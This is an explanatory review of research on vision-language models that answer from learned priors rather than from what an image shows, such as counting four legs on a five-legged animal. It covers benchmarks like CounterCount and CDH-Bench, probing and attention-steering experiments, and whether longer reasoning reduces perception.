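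Removing the background helped far more. The researchers cut the object out of each photograph, and removed or changed the surroundings in the drawn images. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14 percent, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points to 35.12 percent. The familiar setting therefore contributes much to the errors. But only about half of the drop in usual counts turned into correct answers. The rest turned into other wrong answers, whose share rose from about 7 to 27 percent.

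### Expectations that come from the picture itself

The patterned grids test whether a misleading expectation has to come from training. In a 7 × 7 grid, each edge cell contains one circle, each cell in the next ring contains two, and so on up to four in the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, for instance by having two circles where the others in its ring have three. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could have memorised the right number for a cell.

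The models gave the number that fitted the pattern in 43.45 percent of their answers. Since 77.56 percent of all answers were wrong, these made up 56 percent of the errors (43.45 / 77.56). This suggests that a pattern within a picture can mislead a model much as general knowledge does, though less strongly than knowledge of an animal's usual number of legs.

However, a model could make the same mistake without any expectation about the pattern, by reading the cell next to the odd one. Cells in the same ring normally have the same number of circles, so the neighboring cell's count would often fit the pattern. This is a serious alternative explanation because it is hard to find one cell among as many as 144.

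### A larger test with smaller numbers

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish reliance on the usual count from difficulty with counting. They used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures and checked them by hand. Each pair shows the same subject twice, once with its usual number of some part and once with an altered number, such as a giraffe with one head and a giraffe with five. Most of the numbers are small, because models count small numbers better. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four options, which always included the usual count and the altered count.

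The models averaged 91.6 percent on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. On the altered pictures, 39.1 percent of the models' answers were the usual count and 11.4 percent were some other wrong number, so the usual count made up 77 percent of all errors. If the models had picked at random among the three wrong options, it would have made up only a third. Models that had to supply a number themselves gave the usual count 39.3 percent of the time, so the multiple-choice format did not create the effect.

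The human scores are somewhat inflated. Each is based on the majority vote of 25 people per picture, all of whom had to pass a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. They knew that unusual leg counts might come up, while the models were given no such warning. This could explain a few points of the 48-point gap, but hardly all of it.

Difficulty with counting still played some part. Accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 69 percent when the correct count was two to 20 percent when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the normal pictures showed no such decline, which makes sense if models often answer from memory there as well. Accuracy also ranged from 20 percent for bugs to 82 percent for buildings, perhaps because houses vary in how many chimneys they have, while insects always have six legs.

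Models gave the usual count much more often when a part was missing (64 to 67 percent of answers) than when the picture had extra parts (22 to 36 percent). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. Training on real photographs may also encourage the usual count. If a photograph shows only three of a dog's legs, the fourth is usually hidden behind another leg, so "four" is the right answer to "How many legs does this dog have?"

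### Results on newer models

Newer models still make these errors. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the sixteen models on CounterCount's normal pictures, at 96.9 percent, but scored only 47.5 percent on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna both did worse on the altered pictures than the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6 percent) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1 percent). The researchers turned off reasoning for these runs, though turning it on for four open models added only 3.8 points on average.

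On VLMBias, GPT-5 scored 30.72 percent, well above the five original models. Most of the gain came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72 percent, compared with 4.76 percent on the animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on another set of altered pictures and found a similar weakness. GPT-5 answered 93.2 percent of counting questions correctly on the originals but only 15.1 percent on the altered versions, where 84.5 percent of its answers were the expected wrong one. On the same altered pictures, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 19.5 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 14.8 percent.

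It is unclear whether larger models rely more on the usual count. In VLMBias, the larger versions of Pixtral (72.31 against 58.96 percent) and Qwen2.5-VL (67.94 against 52.56 percent) had higher bias rates than the smaller ones. In CounterCount, bias fell with size in every open family except Gemma-3. CounterCount compares more models, so the claim that more knowledge generally makes models more biased looks doubtful.

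### Names, blurring and warnings

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the bias toward the usual count. In one, they stopped naming the subject, so that "this parrot" became "this animal". Accuracy and bias hardly changed, which shows that the model doesn't need the name to show the bias. They conclude that the knowledge must come from the vision side of the model. But the parrot is still visible in the picture, so the language model may recognise it from the visual tokens and then recall the usual count.

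The researchers also blurred everything except the parts to be counted. This raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points and lowered bias by 4.8. They attribute the gain to weaker recognition of the subject, but it could also have come from leaving only the relevant parts sharp, which shows the model where to look. A control that marked the same area without hiding the animal would help separate these effects.

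Warning the models in the prompt that some images were digitally altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, worked about equally well. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points to 53.8 percent. Similar instructions helped even less on VLMBias, where telling models not to assume anything from prior knowledge added 1.87 points and asking them to double-check added 2.70.

A warning should greatly help a model that has good visual evidence but considers altered animals unlikely. Suppose one animal picture in 1,000 shows five legs, and the visual signal is 100 times as likely with five legs as with four. By Bayes' rule, the probability of four legs is 999 / (999 + 100), or 91 percent, so "four" is the better answer. If a warning raises the expected share of five-legged animals to one in three, the same signal makes five legs 98 percent likely. Since the models improved so little, either they made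 poor use of the warning or the visual evidence behind their answers was much weaker than in this example.

An experiment with o4-mini suggests that the errors come from weak visual evidence, at least in that model. Vo and colleagues gave it one labelled example of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The bias rate, the share of answers giving the usual count, fell from 97.25 to 13.04 percent, but accuracy rose only from 0.18 to 8.30 percent. The other 79 percent of answers were neither the usual count nor the correct one. If the model had a clear count from the image and its learned prior had merely outweighed it, far more of these answers should have been right.

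GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52 to 60.81 percent under the same conditions. The model may have achieved some of this improvement without counting. Three quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model could often be right by repeating the number from the five-legged example.

### Attention to the parts being counted

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. They measured the attention from the last input token, where the model predicts its answer, to the visual tokens of the altered part. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those visual tokens received 35.2 percent more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6 percent.

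This correlation fits their claim but has other explanations. A large, clear tail may both attract more attention and be easier to count. Attention may also have little effect on the answer, as in the experiment on image sinks. Vo and colleagues also report cases where models attended to the right region and still answered wrongly.

To test for an effect, Alzahrani and colleagues raised the attention directly. Before the model turns its scores into weights, they added $\log \alpha$ to the score $z_{ij}$ of each token $j$ in the marked region $T$:

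$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = z_{ij} + \log \alpha \quad \text{for } j \in T.$$

This multiplies the odds of attending to the region by $\alpha$. If the region had 10 percent of the attention, $\alpha = 3$ raises its share to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent. The researchers changed only the 5 to 10 percent of attention heads (separate sets of weights) that already focused most on the region. In some runs they also hid all other parts of the image from those heads.

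Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, and bias fell by 4.0 points. The accuracy gains ranged from 0.90 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.78 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers tried twelve settings on each model and reported the best one. If a useless setting changed 10 percent of the 554 answers at random, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, its net effect would typically be about 1.3 points in either direction. The best of twelve independent settings like this would show an average gain of about 2.2 points. The real settings resemble one another, so chance probably contributed less than that, but testing the chosen settings on separate pictures would have removed the doubt about how much of the gain was real.

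The method also needs a person to mark the altered part beforehand. Even with that help, the adjustment removed only about a tenth of the usual-count answers. This is reasonable evidence that some models sometimes fail to use information they have, but it leaves open whether adjusting attention could recover most of the missing 50 percent. More attention may not help if the model never separates and counts the parts. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) avoids the need for marks by highlighting the regions that the model's deeper layers attend to, and reports better accuracy in several model families.

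### Looking for the count inside the model

A more direct approach is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the count from the model's vectors. Vo and colleagues did this with a small version of LLaVA-OneVision and 6,594 pictures of four-legged and five-legged mammals. They gave the probe only averages of the model's vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent, with rectangles as a control because they have no usual count.

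| Source of the answer | 4 or 5 legs | 4 or 5 rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26 | 99.42 |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24 | 98.41 |
| Probe on the last language-model layer | 89.08 | 100.00 |
| The full model's own answer | 49.71 | 65.52 |

The model answered "four" for 99.43 percent of the five-legged animals, although a probe could tell the two kinds of picture apart at every stage. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

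The results for rectangles weaken this conclusion. The model's answers were 34 points less accurate than the encoder probe's for rectangles, compared with 46 points for animals. Much of the loss therefore seems to occur even without a familiar number, perhaps because the language model has only half a billion parameters and counts badly. The probe also had 5,598 labelled training pictures and only two possible answers. It may have learned to spot traces that the image generator left when adding a leg, which would require no counting.

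*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) probed four models on pictures of one to nine simple objects, using the vector at the last text token before the answer. Most kinds of probe recovered the true count well, and from earlier layers than those that best revealed the model's own answer. The true count and the model's answer also corresponded to different directions in the vectors.

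They then pushed the vector from the direction for the model's wrong answer towards the direction for the right one. Accuracy improved, while random pushes reduced it. These directions therefore affect the answer, but choosing the push required knowing the correct count, so the push may have supplied information that the model lacked. A more practical method used a detector to predict when the model was wrong and asked the model again only in those cases, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. The detector does not necessarily recover the count either, since it could rely partly on pictures with many objects being harder.

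*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that depends less on trained probes. It compares full models with direct readouts of the same frozen encoders on six visual tasks. In a matching task, for example, the model sees a point marked in one image and has to choose the corresponding point from four in another. The direct readout picks the point whose vector is most similar to the marked point's. Only the depth readout required training. The table gives percent accuracy for the model with a CLIP encoder, including when the image was blank.

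| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Matching points in the same scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Judging which object is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Matching parts with the same use | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Matching artistic style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Finding the different 3D object | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

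On most tasks, the full model did little better with the image than without it. In the four tasks that Fu and colleagues traced, the readout generally still worked after the projector and through most of the language model's layers, so the information was still present. Training the language model on 5,000 examples of a task usually helped more than training the encoder or the projector, even when the number of trainable parameters was the same.

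This is strong evidence that these models left visual information unused, but the comparison favours the readout. The readout receives the positions of the marked points, while the full model has to find the labels in the image and connect them to the answer options. After training, the language model attended more to those labels and points, so finding them was probably part of the difficulty. The learned preferences in this experiment were for particular answer letters, not for facts such as a dog having four legs.

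Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that training teaches models to turn visual information into words, so they have trouble with things that have no familiar name. This explanation fits unnamed points on an object, but it fits the puma less well because "five legs" is easy to put into words.

### Why a blue strawberry is easier

When an object's colour is altered, models mostly report the colour in the picture. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, made 575 pictures of objects in the wrong colour and 877 pictures with reversed sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models. The models correctly answered 82 to 84 percent of colour questions, such as "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue strawberry, which was at most 4.2 percentage points lower than with normal colours. With reversed sizes, accuracy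 fell by at most 7.8 points.

The models more often made the opposite error, answering from the picture instead of from a fact they had learned. When they were asked what colour most strawberries are, their accuracy fell from 84–87 percent with a normal picture to 38–47 percent with an altered one, where they often answered "blue".

The researchers also converted the vectors in intermediate layers into word probabilities. When a model was shown a blue strawberry and asked about the colour of most strawberries, "red" often became more likely in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. A learned prior can therefore be active inside a model and still be overridden by the visual evidence. Colour probably has an advantage over leg count because nearly every patch of the strawberry shows it. A leg count depends on a few patches, and the model has to separate the legs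 before counting them. The strawberry also appeared on a white background, without the familiar surroundings that increased bias in VLMBias.

Golovanevsky and colleagues switched many answers by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, calculated from the average difference between the states for "this" and "most" questions. Where a model had given the usual answer, adding the vector produced the answer that matched the picture in 92.5 percent of colour cases and 74.6 percent of size cases. These rates are far higher than the gain from adjusting attention in CounterCount, but the task was easier. The models could already report the unusual colour when asked about "this" strawberry, so the vector may mainly have changed which question they answered.

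Models that locate each part have counted much more accurately. Moondream-2B, a small model with a counting function that marks every object it finds, counted the legs correctly for 74.36 percent of the altered animals in VLMBias. Molmo-72B, which marks objects only some of the time, scored 48.90 percent overall and 90.11 percent when it marked them. Which pictures were marked depended on the model, so some of the difference may be because those pictures were easier. Still, the high score suggests that the encoder's output contained enough detail to count the legs in many of these pictures.

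## Scenes that break common sense

A model shown a picture of a mouse hunting a cat may instead describe the usual scene, a cat hunting a mouse. One explanation is that models lack the commonsense knowledge that connects pictures with language. The opposite explanation is that they have this knowledge and rely on it more than on the image.

As with the altered animals, the wrong answers help distinguish these explanations. Models that lack the knowledge should make scattered mistakes, while models that rely on it too much should keep giving the usual answer.

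This kind of test began with two image collections from 2023. WHOOPS! has 500 images that designers made with image generators to violate common sense, and ROME has 1,563 counterintuitive images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) objected in *VLind-Bench* that a wrong answer about such an image can have several causes, and that neither collection lets researchers tell them apart.

### Knowing, noticing and reporting

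Lee and colleagues therefore run several tests before the main one. For a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, they check that the model knows the statue normally holds a torch and that it recognises the statue in the altered picture. They then describe the sword in words and ask what the statue is holding, to identify models that won't contradict common sense even when told to. Only models that pass these tests go on to the main one, where they must answer from the picture alone. All the models tested except GPT-4o relied heavily on learned priors in the main test. However, the recognition test covers only the statue, so a model that mistook the sword for a torch could still pass it.

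Handling these scenes involves three abilities: knowing the ordinary fact, noticing that the image violates it, and reporting what the image shows. It is possible to have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a small child might correctly report an eagle on a pirate's shoulder without knowing that pirates are usually shown with parrots.

Current models usually know the ordinary fact that an unusual image contradicts. For *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,500 images of rare scenes and wrote a four-option question for each. They first asked the questions without the images. Random guessing would have picked the correct, unusual answer about 1,125 times, but GPT-5.5 chose it only 39 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 22 times, so both models clearly knew what to expect. When then shown the images, GPT-5.5 kept its wrong answer on 26 percent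 of questions and Claude on 30 percent. One image shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most models answered 114, the correct sum.

However, commonsense answers differ between models. Without the image, the models' answers agreed less than 80 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave pink as the color of dolphins. A test that uses the same "commonsense" answer for every model will misclassify some errors.

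### Matched pairs in CDH-Bench

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of generated images. Each pair shows nearly the same scene in an ordinary and an altered version. The altered version changes a count in 100 pairs, such as the number of fingers on a hand. It changes a relation in another 100, as when a mouse hunts a cat, and an attribute in the remaining 100, such as the colour of a banana.

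The researchers asked the same two questions about both versions of each image. For a mouth with three rows of teeth, the yes-or-no question was "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?" The multiple-choice question asked how many rows were visible and offered four options, including the usual number and the altered one.

With $A_o$ for accuracy on ordinary images and $A_a$ for accuracy on altered ones, the main measures are

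$$\text{accuracy drop} = A_o - A_a, \qquad \text{relative prior dependency} = \frac{A_o - A_a}{A_o},$$

$$\text{commonsense collapse rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that match the usual one}}{\text{all wrong answers on altered images}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly on ordinary images and 60 on altered ones. Its accuracy drop is 30 points, and its relative prior dependency is 30/90, or 33 percent. If 30 of its 40 errors on altered images are the usual answer, its collapse rate is 75 percent. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give a collapse rate of 33 percent. The collapse rate is a share of errors, so a model with only four errors, three of them the usual answer, would also score 75 percent.

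The table gives the overall results in percent. The last two columns refer to the multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Yes-no, ordinary | Yes-no, altered | Choice, ordinary | Choice, altered | Prior dependency | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 8.2 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.3 | 83.7 | 94.3 | 71.7 | 24.0 | 71.8 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 91.7 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 64.7 | 29.5 | 77.4 |
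| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.0 | 75.9 | 95.6 | 74.4 | 22.2 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.3 | 75.7 | 94.0 | 64.7 | 31.2 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3 | 72.0 | 87.3 | 66.0 | 24.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.3 | 64.0 | 94.3 | 53.3 | 43.5 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3 | 63.7 | 94.7 | 58.9 | 37.8 | 73.2 |

All eight collapse rates are well above 33 percent, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the main cause. On the multiple-choice questions about altered images, GPT-5.4 gave the usual answer about 30 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 11 percent.

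Averaged over the eight models, the categories compare as follows, again in percent or percentage points.

| Category | Yes-no, altered | Yes-no, drop | Choice, altered | Choice, drop | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 71.8 | 14.2 | 65.1 | 28.8 | 87.6 |
| Counts | 78.8 | 15.3 | 62.1 | 26.4 | 63.4 |
| Relations | 75.1 | 19.7 | 73.6 | 21.9 | 75.8 |

Chen and colleagues single out counting as the most persistent weakness, but the averages only partly support this. Multiple-choice accuracy was lowest for altered counts, though it dropped more for attributes because models also counted less well on ordinary images. The lower collapse rate for counts is also consistent with some errors coming from difficulty with counting itself, whereas wrong answers about a banana's colour are nearly always "yellow".

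They also conclude that multiple choice makes the problem worse, since average accuracy on altered images was 75.2 percent on yes-or-no questions and 66.9 percent on multiple choice. But a model that guesses gets half of yes-or-no questions right and only a quarter of four-option ones. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100 gives 50 for yes-or-no questions and 56 for multiple choice. The rescaled drops from ordinary to altered images are almost equal, at 33 and 34 points. The difference between the formats may therefore be mostly due to guessing.

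The matched pairs are also limited evidence about perception, because a model can answer "five fingers" about an ordinary hand from its learned prior without seeing the fingers clearly. This weakens Chen and colleagues' argument that a model that succeeds on the ordinary image and fails on the altered one has probably let its prior override the image.

### Leading questions and generated images

The wording of the questions could exaggerate or hide the effect. In the published yes-or-no examples, the usual state comes first, so "yes" is right for the ordinary image and "no" for the altered one. A model that always answered "yes" would have a relative prior dependency of 100 percent without using any common sense. A bias toward "no" has the opposite effect, and Chen and colleagues suggest it as one reason Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on altered images than on ordinary ones. Averaging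 the accuracies on ordinary and altered images removes most of the benefit of either bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still leads GPT-5.4 on that average, 89.0 to 78.5 percent.

Some multiple-choice questions reveal the anomaly. One asks "What is unusual about the whale's environment?" and offers a small fish tank as an option. This should help a model that is shown the altered image, making the problem look smaller than it is. Ma and colleagues found that models could correctly answer over 15 percent of the items in older tests without any image, partly because of hints like this. Another CDH-Bench question asks whether foam is light or dense, which is hard to tell from a picture. Questions like this may explain why yes-or-no accuracy on ordinary images was only 86 percent for attributes, compared with 94 to 95 percent for counts and relations.

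Models may also fail on generated images because the scenes are impossible or badly drawn. To address this, Ma and colleagues chose scenes that are rare but real and used photographs from the web where they could find enough. The best models still kept their original wrong answers on more than a quarter of the questions, so the effect is not confined to impossible scenes. However, the test still includes generated images, and the overall scores combine results for these images and photographs.

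Models do not always make many errors on generated images. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) asked models to complete statements about WHOOPS! images, such as one about what sits on a pirate's shoulder when the image shows an eagle there. They used only statements that the model completed with the usual answer when it had no image. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer shown in the image in 90 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 92 percent and Gemini 4 Argon in 95 percent, excluding the roughly 10 percent of replies that matched neither the image nor the usual answer. These models are newer than the ones in CDH-Bench, and naming a swapped object is probably easier than counting fingers. The images have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training.

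### Six questions about one strange image

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced ContraSense, which comes closer to testing separately whether a model notices something strange and whether it reports it. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of strange scenes, an image generator drew them, and five people removed mismatches and questions that gave away the answer. The scenes include physical impossibilities and objects with the wrong location, wrong attributes, an absurd size or a contradictory state, such as burning ice. The test has 4,698 questions, six for each image. Four ask about an object's category, its colour, the number of objects and how two objects relate. The other two ask whether an object is counterintuitive and which description captures the main anomaly.

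The score, Contra-Acc, counts an image as correct only if all six answers about it are right. People scored 96.0 percent. GPT-4.1, the best of eight models from 2024 and 2025, scored 60.0 percent, and LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 36.9 percent. This rule makes the gap between people and models look larger than it would on single questions. If errors were independent, a model that got 92 percent of single questions right would get all six right for only about 61 percent of images.

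GPT-4.1 scored 86.1 percent on a separate set of ordinary images, but the two sets don't ask all the same questions. The ordinary set replaces the anomaly question with one about everyday function, which models answered correctly more than 95 percent of the time even when the researchers replaced the image with visual noise. This is more evidence that models know ordinary facts, but it also inflates the drop in score between the two sets, because models could nearly always answer one of the ordinary set's six questions without the image.

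The researchers also selected questions whose correct answers contradict the usual pattern. The table shows the percentage of these questions that three models answered correctly. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

| Question | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 46.0 | 41.3 | 47.6 |
| Colour | 35.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 |
| Number | 41.7 | 35.4 | 56.3 |
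| Relation | 45.7 | 39.0 | 60.0 |
| Whether an object is counterintuitive | 30.9 | 28.3 | 35.6 |
| Which description fits the anomaly | 71.6 | 66.0 | 20.4 |

GPT-4.1 often picked out the anomaly but failed to report a simple attribute, while Qwen2.5-VL often reported the attribute but missed the anomaly. The four closed models did best at recognising the anomaly, but the four open ones, which scored between 20 and 33 percent, did not, although Lin, Su and colleagues write that nearly all models did. GPT-4.1 wrote the original questions, which may have helped it. Even GPT-4.1 seems unreliable at noticing anomalies, because it did poorly when asked whether a particular object was counterintuitive.

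Some of these errors come from the answer format. Most models favoured the first and third options and avoided the fifth, and the scoring program recorded option A whenever it found no clear answer.

### Whether training on text improves answers about images

If a model encodes the anomaly but relies too much on its prior, better training of the language model should help even when the visual encoder stays the same. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*. They asked the model 30 times, without an image, for the usual value of an ordinary fact, such as the colour of strawberries. If at least 24 answers agreed on that value, they replaced it with one that appeared in no more than six. A language model then turned the altered fact into a detailed scene description, which replaced the image during training.

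The researchers kept only questions that Qwen3-VL answered wrongly, and thousands remained. The model had failed to follow evidence given in plain words, so poor vision could not have caused these errors. The researchers first trained it to imitate correct reasoning about these scenes, then to prefer its own correct reasoning to its own incorrect reasoning. The encoder and projector stayed frozen throughout.

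| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CDH-Bench, multiple choice, altered | 54.7 | 67.3 |
| CDH-Bench, yes-no, altered | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| CAIT (reversed roles, such as a rabbit dragging a tiger) | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| VLind-Bench, altered | 75.7 | 86.1 |
| CDH-Bench, ordinary | 94.2 | 94.0 |

Text-only training raised average accuracy on the altered images from 66.8 to 80.4 percent and reduced the share of usual answers from 31.5 to 18.2 percent. Since the encoder and projector had not changed, the visual tokens must already have contained enough information for many of the newly correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same, so the model hadn't simply learned to prefer strange answers.

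The gains may be smaller on other kinds of scene, because ten of VLind-Bench's eleven topics, including folklore, landmarks and weight, appear under the same names in the list of categories used to create the training data, although the researchers removed the specific objects in the tests. Scores also depend heavily on the setup. Chen and colleagues measured 42.0 percent for the untrained model on the altered multiple-choice questions, nearly 13 points below Ling and colleagues' starting figure, a difference as large as the gain from training.

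Ma and colleagues got a similar result with simpler material. They fine-tuned the same model on single sentences about rare but real exceptions to its strongest priors. The share of questions on which it kept its original wrong answer fell from 42.7 to 35.1 percent, and its scores on four general tests changed by less than 2 points. This gives limited support to the missing-knowledge explanation, that the model had learned the rule but may have learned too little about the exceptions.

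Ling and colleagues go further and conclude that perception is not the bottleneck, but their other evidence for this is weaker. When they sampled eight answers per question instead of one, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 points. But a model guessing at random among four options would pick the correct one at least once in eight tries 90 percent of the time. They also asked Qwen3-VL to describe the relevant detail before answering. This corrected only 35 of its 132 errors, and they did not test it on the questions the model had already answered correctly, where it might have introduced new errors.

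One example from Ling and colleagues shows why the cause is hard to determine. For a picture of a chair floating in mid-air, seven of eight sampled answers described its legs as resting on the rug. They treat this as a false justification for an answer the model had already reached, but the model may simply have misperceived the chair.

### How clear the image is and how strong the prior is

Vankadaru and DuTell measured both influences on the same WHOOPS! images, using eleven open models. They blurred the images or added noise, and they measured the strength of the prior by how much the model favoured the usual answer when it had no image. Their formula for the probability $P$ that the model follows the image is

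$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c,$$

where $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, $\pi$ is the strength of the prior, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to each model. For LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22. If it follows a clear image 73 percent of the time, the formula predicts that the strongest blur, which lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 1/65, reduces this to 43 percent. Raising $\pi$ by 1 reduces it from 73 to about 69 percent.

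Blur lowered the models' reliance on the image whether the prior was weak or strong, so weak evidence and a strong prior each reduce that reliance. But image clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation in answers, so they are poor predictors of any single answer.

On heavily blurred images, sharpening the object that contradicts the prior raised the share of answers that followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points, while sharpening an equal area elsewhere did little. Enlarging the object or increasing its contrast did not help when the image was already clear. The remaining errors on clear images are therefore unlikely to come from the object being too small or faint. They seem to arise when the model reports what it sees, as in the text-training results.

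Correcting that step inside the model proved difficult. Vankadaru and DuTell found a small set of attention heads that carry the image's evidence into the answer, but amplifying them reversed only 12 to 33 percent of the errors. The same heads also help the model process ordinary images, so a stronger correction could change answers that are already right.

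## Whether longer reasoning makes models see less

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps could help with strange pictures, because the model can count an animal's legs one by one or check whether its first guess fits. They could also cause errors, because each step adds text that competes with the image for attention, and an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later step.

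*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from, using five tests of perception and hallucination. The reasoning models did worse at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one example, a reasoning model counted four people as three.

Some developers used only reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Others first fine-tuned the model to imitate written solutions, then used reinforcement learning. On four of the tests, the base model scored highest, models trained with reinforcement learning alone came next, and models trained with both methods came last.

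The reasoning models in these comparisons write more than their base models, but they have also had further training, often on mathematics. Narrow training can weaken other skills even if the answers stay short. Liu and colleagues trained no models themselves, so they could not separate the effects of training data, training method and answer length.

### Making one model reason for longer

Varying the length of reasoning within a single model avoids comparing models that were trained differently. Liu and colleagues did this in three ways. The simplest was to set a fixed limit on the number of reasoning tokens. In the second, they let the model reason within a limit of 4,096 tokens, then appended the word "Wait" to make it continue.

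The third method changes the model's internal state. The researchers sorted a model's reasoning texts into long and short ones and averaged its vectors over the reasoning tokens of each group. With $S^\ell_{\text{long}}$ and $S^\ell_{\text{short}}$ for the two averages at layer $\ell$, they replaced the model's current vector $S^\ell$ by

$$S^\ell + \alpha \left( S^\ell_{\text{long}} - S^\ell_{\text{short}} \right).$$

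A positive $\alpha$ makes the model reason for longer and a negative one makes it stop sooner. They used values from −0.15 to 0.15.

Accuracy usually rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. The best length depended on the task, and was longer for problems in MathVista, a test of mathematics with diagrams and charts, than for questions designed to catch hallucinations. In one case, the model correctly reported a grey wall after reasoning for a normal length but answered incorrectly when the researchers made it reason longer.

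The third method does not isolate the effect of length. Models tend to write more about hard questions, so the difference between the two averages may partly reflect difficulty. Changing the vectors in every layer may also disturb the model directly, which could explain some of the decline at the longest lengths. The other two methods avoid these problems, although a fixed limit can cut the model off before it finishes. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern with both.

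A further test suggests that length is not the main reason these models do worse than their base models. The researchers kept the format of a reasoned answer but left the reasoning empty. Accuracy fell well below its normal level on both perception and reasoning tasks. If too much reasoning were the problem, perception should have moved back towards the base model's level. The models may simply have been unused to answering after an empty passage, but the result fits better with a loss caused by training.

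### A score for the trade-off

Models do best on mathematics and perception at different reasoning lengths, so Liu and colleagues proposed a measure that covers a range of lengths. Their test, RH-Bench, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing collections. GPT-4o grades answers to the open-ended perception questions from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination.

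For each length $T$, the model gets a reasoning score $R_T$ and a perception score $H_T$, where a higher $H_T$ means fewer hallucinations. The researchers rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the $n$ pairs by reasoning score, and compute the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \frac{R_{(i+1)} - R_{(i)}}{2} \left( H_{(i+1)} + H_{(i)} \right).$$

Suppose a model scores 40, 50 and 60 percent on reasoning at three lengths, and 60, 65 and 55 percent on perception. Rescaled by the model's own lowest and highest scores, these become 0, 0.5 and 1 for reasoning and 0.5, 1 and 0 for perception. The area under the curve of perception against reasoning is 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. A second model that scored 20 points lower on everything would also get 0.625, because the rescaling removes differences in overall score.

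The published scores show a similar problem. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the six 7-billion-parameter models and one smaller model.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Tokens per perception answer | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-7B | Reinforcement only | 62.3 | 90 | 51.8 | 0.63 |
| MM-R1-7B | Reinforcement only | 60.3 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
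| MM-Eureka-7B | Reinforcement only | 62.0 | 140 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | Both stages | 59.2 | 188 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | Reinforcement only | 63.3 | 110 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | Both stages | 55.7 | 163 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| Ocean-R1-3B | Reinforcement only | 52.8 | 131 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
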